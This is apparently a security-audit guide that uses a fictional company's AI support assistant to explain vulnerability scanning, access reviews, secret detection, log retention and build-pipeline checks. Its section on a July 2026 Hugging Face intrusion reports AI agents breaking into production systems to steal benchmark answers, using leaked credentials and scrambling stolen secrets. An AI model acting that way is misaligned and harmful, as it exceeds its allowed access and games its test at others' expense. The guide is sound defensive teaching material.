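The identifier includes the hash of one image, so the statement doesn't cover later builds. The training machines need their own statement, with the status "affected" and a planned repair.

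Grype and Trivy can read VEX statements and hide the matches that those statements rule out. An auditor should therefore ask for the scan results both with and without the statements applied, then test the reasons for the hidden matches. Even a true statement can hide an alert that matters. For example, while the server was loading pickles without restrictions, an engineer could have correctly written that it never ran the flawed weights-only code. That statement would have hidden the alert even though the server would run any code in a model file.

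Larkfield should still upgrade PyTorch on every machine. It needs the fix for training anyway, and an upgrade is easier to maintain than an argument that someone has to recheck after every build.

### Langflow: a listed flaw that attackers use

The forgotten test copy of the assistant in Larkfield's cloud account is more urgent. An engineer built it with version 1.2.0 of Langflow, a program for assembling AI applications in a visual editor, and anyone on the internet can reach it.

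MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) lists every Langflow version before 1.3.0 as affected. An attacker can use Langflow's code-checking endpoint to run code on the server without logging in. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8. MITRE published the record on 7 April 2025, and CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue four weeks later. CISA also rates the attack as automatable and as giving the attacker total control.

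CISA's deadline for fixing such a flaw is three days, and it also calls for a check for intruders, whether or not the machine is exposed. The check is essential here because attackers have been using the flaw since at least May 2025, and an upgrade wouldn't remove someone who had already got in. Larkfield should disconnect the test copy, keep its disk for investigation and replace every key it held. Nobody uses the copy, so there is no reason to put it back online.

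The match is easy because the record gives a clear package name and version range. Larkfield missed it only because nobody had scanned that machine.

### Ray: a real exposure that scanners can miss

A scan of the right machine may still miss the exposure in Ray, which Larkfield uses to retrain its adapter. Ray runs jobs that people submit. In 2023 the security company Bishop Fox reported that Ray didn't require a login by default, so anyone who could reach its job service over a network could run commands. The issue became CVE-2023-48022.

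TechTarget reported that Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed four other flaws but disputed this one, calling it a feature. Anyscale says Ray is meant to run code and belongs inside a strictly controlled network. That reasonably describes the design, but people can still deploy Ray elsewhere. In 2024 the security company Oligo said attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, while Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation.

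The catalogues recorded the disputed flaw slowly and inconsistently. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. GitHub's separate record listed no affected packages in October 2024, as a copy in CERT.dk's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) shows, so it gave scanners nothing to match. GitHub didn't review the record until 30 September 2025, 22 months after publication. The current version, in OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023), covers every release up to 2.49.2. The Python advisory database added the flaw on 29 June 2026, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-517* (2026).

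These ranges probably end at 2.49.2 because that was the newest release when GitHub reviewed the record. Larkfield runs 2.51.1, which is outside all of them but still lacks token authentication. Ray added that feature in 2.52.0 but left it off by default, which NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* describes as a separate flaw.

Ratings of the disputed flaw also conflict. Shodan's *CVE-2023-48022* gives it an EPSS score of 91.8%, higher than 99.7% of scored flaws, but a copy of the record in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) shows that it wasn't in KEV as of about May 2026. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* adds that internet-wide searches for vulnerable machines can leave out disputed flaws.

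Larkfield's scan does flag Ray 2.51.1, but for a different flaw. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page could run commands on a developer's computer if the developer visited it in Firefox or Safari while Ray was running. Ray 2.52.0 fixed this in November 2025. CISA added the flaw to KEV, with a three-day deadline, almost nine months later, so a flaw's absence from KEV is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

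If Larkfield upgrades to 2.52.0, the scan will stop reporting CVE-2025-62593, but the training machines will still accept jobs from anyone on the office network until someone turns on token authentication. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns authentication on by default for local clusters, and 2.61 extends this to all clusters. Even in 2.59, one common start-up command runs Ray without authentication if no token is available, and administrators can switch authentication off in either release.

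The auditor therefore can't tell from the version number whether the training machine is exposed. The auditor submits a harmless job from an ordinary staff laptop without a token, asking only for the machine's name. The job runs, which confirms the exposure regardless of the dispute over the CVE. Larkfield should require a token and restrict which machines can reach the job service. It should also encrypt the connection, because Ray otherwise sends the token as readable text.

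### Components that catalogues describe badly or not at all

CVE records mostly describe flaws in software with version numbers, so they rarely cover individual models. Larkfield's malicious embedding model has no CVE number, and no dependency scanner would have reported it. Searching CVE records also helps little with a hosted service such as the ticket server, whose vendor doesn't publish version numbers. The auditor has to ask the vendor which flaws it has fixed and when.

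Some projects catalogue AI problems separately, but their records may not add much. AVID, an AI vulnerability database, includes the disputed Ray flaw because so many AI pipelines use Ray. Its entry repeats the description from the CVE record, including the two version numbers, so it wouldn't help with Larkfield's version 2.51.1.

Components are harder to find when developers copy another project's source code or compiled program into their own package. For example, a Python package might contain an old copy of llama.cpp, but its name and version wouldn't show this. A scanner that looks up only the outer package will miss flaws in the copy.

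Some vulnerability records include code fingerprints, such as the hashes of individual lines and functions in Ray's source code in OSV's *CVE-2025-62593*. A tool can compare these hashes with the code in another project to detect a copy without knowing its version. This only works if the project's source code is available. Some of the hashes also come from test files, so the auditor still has to check whether the matching code runs.

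The NVD has also become less complete as a source for scanners. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to add details to every CVE record. It now gives priority to flaws listed in KEV and flaws in software that federal agencies use or that meets the US government's definition of "critical", according to SecurityWeek (2026) and Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment*. NIST still lists other flaws but hasn't scheduled work on them. It also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one.

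Some NVD records lack product names, and Tenable points out that this hurts scanners that depend on those names. Records for less common AI libraries are likely to be among them, so an auditor should search for these libraries in OSV and on the projects' own security pages. Anyone can also email NIST to ask it to complete a particular record.

### More published flaws and less time to repair them

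NIST made the change because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and they are still rising. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) projects 65,632 new CVEs for 2026, about 36% more than the 48,185 that Trend Micro (2026) reports for 2025. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) attributes the increase to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting.

The total overstates how fast people are finding new flaws. Gamblin notes that part of the growth may come from GitHub adding older advisories and the security company VulnCheck publishing heavily, and that the total could fall short if either slows down. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that the share of flaws needing fast action has held steady during 2026, and according to Trend Micro, the share rated critical has roughly halved. For most organisations,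 the surge probably adds more sorting than urgent repair.

Organisations may need to apply urgent patches faster. When a developer releases a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and AI can speed this up. CISA warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks, but gives no measurement of the effect.

A monthly scan is too slow for a three-day deadline. If Larkfield scans every 30 days, a newly published flaw will go unnoticed for 15 days on average. With a daily scan, the average is half a day. Daily scans take little computing time because the scanner can read the stored component list instead of opening every image again. Larkfield has to update that list after every build and assign someone to read the alerts.

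## Looking for unauthorised access

An intruder with a working key doesn't need a software flaw, so Larkfield could fix every known vulnerability and still have unauthorised users in its systems. The auditor has to find out who could get in, by checking permission settings, leaked keys and exposed services, and who did get in, mostly from logs. The two answers can differ because a system can be exposed for a year without anyone finding it.

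### Reviewing permissions

The auditor begins by listing every account that can log in, including those of employees and contractors and the service accounts that programs use. For each account, the auditor notes who is responsible for it, what it is for, when it last logged in and when its password or key expires. Service accounts need particular care because they can remain for years after the programs that used them are gone.

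The auditor then checks what each identity can do with the assistant's files and services. Permission to read and permission to change carry different risks:

| Item | Risk if the wrong person can read or use it | Risk if the wrong person can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Theft of the model | A backdoor or a malicious file |
| Training datasets | Exposure of customers' messages | Unwanted behaviour in the next adapter |
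| Prompts | Disclosure of internal rules | New instructions to the assistant |
| Logs | Exposure of conversations, and sometimes of keys | Removal of an intruder's traces |
| Vector database | Exposure of the stored text | False passages in later answers |
| Model endpoint, the address that accepts requests | Free use of the model without the company's limits | Replacement or deletion of the model |

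An AI agent should have its own identity. If Larkfield's assistant used an engineer's account, it would have all of that engineer's permissions, and the logs would show its actions as the engineer's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with fixed limits.

An access matrix sets out these permissions in one place. Larkfield has already stopped ordinary staff from overwriting the adapter, and this matrix shows the settings after that repair:

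| Identity | Language model | Adapter | Training tickets | Prompts | Conversation logs | Vector database | Model endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff | None | None | None | Read | Read | None | None |
| Engineers | Read | Read | None | Read, change | Read | Read | Use |
| Build pipeline | Read | Read, change | Read | Read | None | None | None |
| Inference server | Read | Read | None | None | None | None | None |
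| Help-page importer | None | None | None | None | None | Read, change | None |
| Assistant | None | None | None | Read | Add | Read, change | Use |

The auditor compares each cell with what the job requires. The assistant needs to search the vector database but not to change it. Someone who stole the assistant's key could add a false help page with an instruction to refund every late parcel, and the assistant would then retrieve that page for other customers. The auditor confirms that the key allows changes by using it to add a harmless page to a test copy of the database.

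The assistant has this permission because an engineer gave it the importer's key to save time. Removing the permission from the key would stop the importer from working, so Larkfield has to create a separate read-only key for the assistant. With a shared key, the database log also records every change under the same name, so the auditor can't tell whether the importer or the assistant made it.

A matrix based on settings can miss indirect access. For example, Larkfield's engineers can't change the adapter directly, but an engineer who can edit the build script without approval can make the pipeline change it.

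### Searching for leaked secrets

A secret is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. Anyone who finds one gets the permissions of the identity it belongs to, so a leaked secret can let people bypass even a careful access matrix.

Gitleaks and TruffleHog are two widely used tools for finding secrets. Gitleaks searches text for the formats of known keys, and some of its rules also require the string to look random. It can search a code repository's whole history, which can still contain keys deleted from the current files. TruffleHog also recognises key formats, but it then tries many of the keys on the services that issued them to see which still work. These tests send the keys over the internet and leave entries in the services' logs, so the auditor should get permission first and record the time of the test.

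The auditor should search for secrets in more than program code. A notebook, in which data scientists mix code with its results, saves whatever the code printed, including any keys. Deleting a file in one layer of a container image leaves it readable in the layer below. Logs, datasets and the settings files for tool servers can also contain secrets.

Suppose Gitleaks reports 63 matches at Larkfield, but they contain only 21 different strings. Seventeen are examples from documentation or test data. Of the other four, TruffleHog confirms that two still work and one doesn't. It can't check the fourth, which opens Larkfield's own vector database, so the auditor tries it by hand. It works, and it is the key that the importer and the assistant share. An engineer had printed it in a notebook. An auditor who looked only at TruffleHog's verified results would have missed it.

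Larkfield should cancel each working key before tidying up the files, because someone may already have copied the key. The auditor then searches the logs for uses of those keys that nobody can explain.

Leaks of this kind are common. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted about 1.3 million leaked keys for AI services in public GitHub code during 2025, 81% more than the year before, in its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. Some of those keys may no longer have worked when GitGuardian found them. In 2025, the security company Wiz reported finding verified secrets on GitHub for 65% of the leading AI companies it examined, although such companies presumably know more about AI keys than most businesses do.

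### Finding exposed services

Like older versions of Ray, many model servers and databases don't require a key or login by default because their developers don't expect strangers to reach them.

The auditor collects Larkfield's public addresses and domain names from its cloud accounts, then scans them from a machine outside the company. Each network service listens on a numbered port. These are the usual ones for some common AI software:

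| Service | Usual port | Harmless test without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, which runs language models | 11434 | Ask for the list of models |
| vLLM, an inference server | 8000 | Ask for the list of models |
| Qdrant, a vector database | 6333 | Ask for the names of its collections |
| Jupyter, which runs notebooks | 8888 | Ask for the list of files |
| MLflow, which records training runs | 5000 | Ask for the list of experiments |

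Administrators can choose ports other than the defaults, so the auditor should scan every port and include any internet-facing MCP servers. An open port alone isn't a finding, because the service may require a password. If the service returns a list of models without one, strangers can at least read from it. The auditor can then send a short prompt to check whether strangers can also run the models.

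*Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (Cisco Talos, 2025) found about 1,100 Ollama servers on the open internet, roughly a fifth of which had models ready to use. *Silent Brothers* (SentinelLABS and Censys, 2026) found about 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. The two counts can't be compared directly to measure growth, because the second includes every host seen over 293 days, while Talos made a much shorter search. The larger total may also count some hosts on home connections more than once, because their addresses change.

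At Larkfield, the outside scan finds nothing new now that the Langflow test copy is offline. The auditor repeats the scan from an ordinary office laptop and finds that the inference server accepts requests without a key. The auditor had built the matrix from permission settings, which this server doesn't check, so the matrix wrongly showed that support staff had no access to the model endpoint. Requests sent directly to the server also bypass the gateway, so they don't appear in the gateway's log.

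### The logs that show who got in

An auditor can't reconstruct an intrusion from logs that nobody kept. These are the main ones for the assistant:

| Log | What it should record | How long Larkfield keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| File storage | Who read or changed each file, and from which address | 90 days for changes; doesn't record reads |
| Cloud account | Logins, new keys and changes to permissions | 90 days |
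| Gateway | The key, source address, model, time and size of each request | 12 months |
| Tool servers | The caller, tool, parameters, result and conversation number | 30 days |
| Network | Source, destination, time and amount of data | 90 days |
| Servers and containers | Programs that started and sensitive files they opened | 30 days |

A company that runs its containers on Kubernetes also needs the Kubernetes audit log, which records requests to manage them. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, recommends combining this log and the cloud log with the logs from servers and containers. A server's log may show a program collecting a credential, but the thief will often use it elsewhere.

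Logs should be kept for at least as long as a problem could go unnoticed. Larkfield may have been running its malicious embedding model since May, but its network log starts in September. The log shows the server contacting the attacker's address after every restart, but nobody can now find out what the server sent between May and September.

Twelve months is a sensible minimum for keeping the assistant's audit logs. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires 12 months of logs, with the latest three months available immediately. Larkfield's payment systems probably have to meet this standard already, so the company could apply the same rule here.

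An intruder who controls a server can delete its logs, so each server should send copies to a separate account that the server can't alter. To test this, the auditor performs a harmless action from a known account, such as opening a test file, and looks for the entry. At Larkfield, the auditor discovers through this test that the storage log leaves out reads.

### Signs of theft and misuse

Someone stealing model weights has to read a large file and move it out of the company. Larkfield's language model is about 4.1 GB, so a single outgoing transfer of that size from the inference server would stand out. A thief could instead send 137 MB a day for 30 days, which might pass for normal traffic. However, anyone can download this model legally. The adapter is more sensitive because its training data came from customers' tickets. It is only 80 MB, so the auditor would need to know who read it,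 but Larkfield doesn't record that.

A stolen API key is often used from an unfamiliar location. Elastic has rules that raise an alarm when a long-lived key is first used from a new IP address, or when the same token is used from several addresses. Travelling staff and cloud servers with changing addresses will also set off some of these alarms. A jump in spending, or requests for models that the company doesn't use, can also point to theft. For a hosted model, the auditor can compare the supplier's usage record with the gateway's log. If a request appears only in the supplier's record, someone sent it without going through the gateway.

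Misuse of a tool's token is harder to spot because a thief's requests look like the assistant's, so the auditor tries to match every tool call to a conversation. At Larkfield, every call to the ticket server has a match, but one of the order server's 412 refunds in the last 30 days doesn't. The order server doesn't require callers to identify themselves, and its log shows only that the request came from an office laptop's address. The auditor can report the unexplained refund but can't tell who requested it.

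This comparison would miss a refund made after a false instruction in a ticket, because the refund call would have a matching conversation. The auditor therefore also checks that each order belonged to the customer in the conversation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested many of these methods in practice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. The company published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July, and Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary. The agent was taking ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes the agent broke in to steal the answers.

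Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent, but OpenAI explained in a longer report in August that agents in separate test runs had shared credentials and methods. They worked from a code-testing application that somebody had put on the internet without a login. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. Scanning that dataset for secrets before publication might have caught the credentials.

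On 11 July an agent published a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes datasets automatically, and the settings in this one made a processing worker open files on its own machine and return their contents. The worker checked web addresses against an approved list, but the list didn't cover local files. The agents obtained production credentials this way. Later that day they ran commands by using a second flaw in how the worker handled templates in a dataset's settings. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

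One badly configured credential made the intrusion much worse. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several clusters (groups of machines that run containers together) shared a credential, and a setup error had given it full administrator rights. Larkfield's shared database key is a smaller version of the same mistake. OpenAI describes the agents' access a little more narrowly, as administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged container in another. It says they got from the first worker to that level of access in less than 13 hours.

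noze gives the number of actions that Hugging Face recovered for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up the outside base and a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading to other systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

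The total is 17,613, which matches Hugging Face's replay page for the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, said that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud service was a "dry run", which simulates an action without carrying it out. Amazon's EC2 service answers a permitted dry run with an error code. An auditor who searches only for successful requests could therefore miss an intruder testing what a stolen credential can do.

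Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that an AI system connected the separate warnings but rated their severity too low to alert the staff on call. This delayed the company's response to an attack that ran through a weekend.

Some of the traffic was also hard to distinguish from normal use. A script on the workers fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded its results there. Elastic's recommended check for connections to unusual destinations wouldn't have caught this, because the workers were Hugging Face servers connecting to their own company's site.

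### Reading 17,000 log entries

Investigators got much of their evidence from the attacker. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from the outside base, then matched them with its own platform's logs. Most victims won't have the attacker's logs, so their reconstructions will probably be less complete. Even with those logs, the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered may not be all the agents took.

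Hugging Face used language models to read the records, build the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The models also helped with data that the agent had scrambled. According to noze, searching the logs for readable secrets found only a quarter of those that investigators recovered. The investigators found the rest after working out the agent's encoding and its key. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found in the first search, it would have left most of the stolen ones in use.

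Hugging Face had first tried commercial models hosted by other companies. The work required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

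Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. Larkfield could do this with logs from an old, harmless incident. A person should still compare the model's main conclusions with the original entries, because a language model can misread a log and an attacker may have written instructions to the model into it.

### Identifying the source and replacing credentials

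Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its test systems. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account.

Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account. The match was possible because Hugging Face had kept a record of which credentials the attacker took. OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July. It later added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services.

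ZenML reports that Hugging Face responded by replacing credentials even for clusters where it had seen no access. The company also gave each cluster its own credential, rebuilt the affected core systems and added alerts for tokens used from unexpected places. Replacing every credential takes a lot of work, but it protects against thefts that the logs don't show. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedies are the same as for a human attacker: narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of service accounts.

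### What "no evidence of tampering" means

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that the site hosts). The timeline gave more detail about what investigators had found untouched:

| System | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Published container images and packages | Unchanged | Their hashes matched the expected ones |
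| Dataset server's database | The agent read it but didn't change it or copy it in bulk | Network records, for the copying |
| Customers' content | The agent read five datasets connected with hacking tests, and no others | The reconstructed timeline |
| Source code | The agent had permission to make changes, but reviewers found no unauthorised ones | A review of changes, branches and automated workflows |

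A matching hash is direct evidence, but a lack of suspicious log entries is useful only if the log would have recorded the activity and someone checked the right part of it.

In August, OpenAI reported that its agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. On 13 July, the agents also changed a private repository, proposed merging the change into the main code and triggered an automated workflow. The change never reached a release, and the branch that contained it no longer exists.

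This doesn't contradict the statement of 16 July, which covered only public material. It is harder to reconcile with the later finding, as noze summarises it, that there were no unauthorised branches. The reviewers may have examined only the branches that still existed, or meant that no unauthorised change survived. The repository's audit log could settle the question if it recorded the deletion.

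Readers can better judge a negative finding when investigators state what they examined. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the dates covered, the number of days the investigators spent at OpenAI (six) and the terms on which OpenAI could remove information.

Larkfield's auditor has found no record of anyone stealing the adapter, but the storage log never recorded who read the file. Writing "no evidence of theft" would therefore be true but misleading. The auditor writes instead: "Larkfield did not record who read the adapter, so the audit could not determine whether anyone copied it." The auditor can be more definite about changes: "The storage log shows that only the build pipeline changed the adapter between 10 September and 8 December 2026. Larkfield has no earlier records."

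## Checking the build pipeline and the scanners themselves

Larkfield's build pipeline has more power than most of the people and programs in the access matrix, because it holds the keys to replace the adapter and to publish the container image that runs the assistant. Every build also runs third-party code, including packages, setup scripts and security scanners, any of which may be able to read those keys.

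Attackers exploited this combination in March 2026, when they altered the vulnerability scanner Trivy and collected secrets from the pipelines that ran it. They used one set of stolen keys to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway library that does the same job as Larkfield's. Trend Micro found that the campaign wasn't aimed at AI systems in particular, but AI gateways are valuable to thieves because they hold keys to many other services.

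### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack began in late February with an automated job in Trivy's GitHub repository. Akamai (2026) traces the first theft to a misconfigured `pull_request_target` trigger, which starts a job when someone proposes a code change and can give that job access to the project's secrets. If the job then runs anything from the proposal, a stranger's code can read them. An auditor could have found the weakness by searching the workflow files for the trigger or by running zizmor, a tool that looks for such mistakes. A vulnerability scan would have missed it because the fault was in Trivy's own settings and had no CVE number.

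Trivy's maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that they left some old ones working. According to the CVE record, MITRE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a working token to steal the new credentials. An auditor who checked only that every credential was newer than the theft could therefore have approved a failed repair. A better check is whether the maintainers cancelled the last old credential before they created the first new one.

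At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers changed 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, a ready-made build step that runs Trivy. They also changed all seven tags of a related step, `setup-trivy`, and published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. Tags, like version labels on a model hub, can later point to different code, so pipelines that requested `trivy-action` by tag began running the attackers' code even though nobody had edited those pipelines.

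The malicious script first searched the build machine, including the memory of the program running the job, for secrets and sent them to the attackers. It then ran the real scan, so the build finished with normal results.

Pinning the step to a full commit hash would have prevented this. Checking the version number in a component list would not have revealed the attack, because the number hadn't changed. The history looked normal at a glance because the attackers had copied the author, date and message of each original commit. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags. A careful reviewer might have noticed that the new commits lacked GitHub's signature, or that a commit dated 2021 was built on one from March 2026.

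Aqua Security says it contained the attack by about 20:38 UTC, but it lists exposure periods that lasted until 21:42 for Trivy 0.69.4 and 05:40 the next morning for `trivy-action`. Anyone checking old build logs should use the later times. The attackers also regained access and published two more malicious Trivy images on 22 March.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to scan its own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three weaknesses that allowed a break-in through this scan. All the build steps shared one environment, the publishing keys were stored there as long-lived values, and the pipeline didn't pin its version of Trivy. An auditor could have exposed the first two by adding a harmless step next to the scanner that printed the names of the secrets it could read. A search for leaked secrets would not have flagged the keys, since they were where LiteLLM meant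 to keep them.

The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they apparently bypassed the normal build and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the compromise. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) presents the case as a mismatch between source code and published package, which an auditor can detect by comparing the two.

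The malware was discovered partly by luck. Version 1.82.8 included a file that ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started Python again, which started the malware again, until one user's computer ran out of memory. That user investigated, and FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the release to PyPI.

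The campaign also reached the Telnyx package on PyPI and KICS, a scanner made by Checkmarx, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Wiz (2026) names the European Commission and Cisco among the victims.

### How long the bad versions were available, and how severe the flaw was

Published accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions could be installed, from 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM says they were available for "about 40 minutes" before PyPI quarantined the package, but it also treats anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC as possibly affected. PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00, which was 5 hours and 21 minutes after the first upload.

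PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the time from upload to quarantine of the malicious LiteLLM versions as 2 hours and 32 minutes. This is the best figure, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the records. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before that report. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above the usual rate of about 1,700 for all LiteLLM versions combined.

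Counting from 10:39, the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC. LiteLLM published a script for finding affected builds on GitHub, but its default search period ends at 12:44, so it could miss builds from the 27 minutes before the quarantine. An auditor should extend the search to at least 16:00, and later if the audited company keeps its own copies of downloaded packages.

The severity scores differ because they use different versions of CVSS. Intruder's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) lists 9.4 under version 4.0 and 8.8 under version 3.1. GitHub assigned the higher score, and Akaoma's *CVE-2026-33634 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) attributes the version 3.1 score to the NVD. On 25 March, NVD's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail* (2026) still showed only GitHub's score. GitHub's score includes serious harm to other systems, while the NVD's covers only the affected component. Auditors can quote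 either score as long as they include the CVSS version.

Neither score could have been used to warn anyone in time, because the CVE record appeared on 23 March, four days after the attackers changed the tags. The record lists every version of `trivy-action` before 0.35.0 as affected, so a scanner may now flag a pipeline that had pinned an old version by hash and never ran the malicious code.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

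LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March, with separate environments and stricter release controls. But on 21 October 2026 the new pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they had to cancel the key, but nobody did. An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

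The internal tool held an access token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, with all the owner's permissions. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers, then tried to make the release program fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. When that change was not approved, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to speed up releases so that any two engineers could start and approve one, and the attacker had tokens for two engineers.

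PyPI carried the malicious version for about an hour and 45 minutes, and the container images stayed up for almost an hour longer. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The official container image was safe in March because it used pinned packages, but in October the attacker published malicious images too.

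An auditor could have caught the original mistake at any time from May to October by trying the leaked key. Searching a fresh copy of the repository for secrets would probably have missed the key, because staff had overwritten the commit, though GitHub can still serve an overwritten commit to anyone who knows its identifier. Checking the signature or using short-lived publishing credentials wouldn't have helped, because the attacker controlled the LiteLLM pipeline that signed the release and receives such credentials. Comparing the package with LiteLLM's official source could have exposed the malware, but only after the package was released.

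### Six tests for a build pipeline

The two attacks suggest six tests. The last column gives the results at Larkfield.

| Test | What the auditor does | Result at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party steps are pinned | Searches the build files for outside steps, images and downloads, and checks that each has a full hash | 3 of 11 are pinned; the scanner isn't |
| Publishing credentials expire quickly | Lists every credential that can publish, with its age and expiry date | The password for publishing images is two years old and never expires |
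| Steps receive only the secrets they need | Adds a step that prints the names, not the values, of the secrets it can read | The scanning step can read all 14, including the publishing password |
| Staff replaced every credential after an incident | Lists everything the intruder could have read, then tries each old credential | 2 of the 23 keys on the inference server still work |
| Releases match their source | Rebuilds the image from the recorded commit and compares the files | One script in the image isn't in the repository |
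| One person can't change the release rules | Tries to weaken the rules on a test copy from an engineer's account | The change takes effect without approval |

For the first test, the auditor also has to check what each pinned step downloads. A step pinned by hash may still fetch the newest version of the scanner it runs, in which case the pin protects only the step's own code.

Larkfield can replace its old publishing password with a credential that the build service issues for each release and that expires within minutes. PyPI offers this as Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted after the March attack. A malicious program could still use the credential before it expires, so the scanner and the publishing step also need separate environments.

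The fourth test covers Larkfield's response to the malicious embedding model. Staff replaced 21 of the 23 keys and closed the ticket. The other two still work and give access to the help-desk system and an old storage account that nobody remembered. The auditor found both by compiling the list of keys from the server's files and settings rather than from the ticket.

Comparing a release with its source takes some judgement. Two builds of the same code often produce images with different hashes because their timestamps differ, so the auditor compares the individual files. Packages can also contain files that the build generates, including compiled programs. LiteLLM's October malware was compiled, so an auditor would have had to build the official source and compare the results to be sure that the malware didn't belong. The source must come from the project's known repository, because an attacker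 who controls the pipeline may have changed the source address in it.

The script that exists only in Larkfield's image is a harmless debugging aid. An engineer left it on the build server, and every build since has copied it into the image. An intruder on that server could have added malware the same way.

### Running audit tools safely

The auditor's scanners need similar precautions. A scanner has to read most of the system it examines, and people often run it with administrator rights so that it doesn't miss anything. An attacker who has tampered with the scanner gains those rights.

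At Larkfield, the auditor runs each scanner on a disposable machine that holds no passwords or keys, and gives it a read-only copy of the files. The auditor exports container images to files and scans those, because giving a scanner access to the Docker service usually gives it control of the whole machine. The auditor installs a fixed version of each tool, checks its hash, and records the version and hash with the results.

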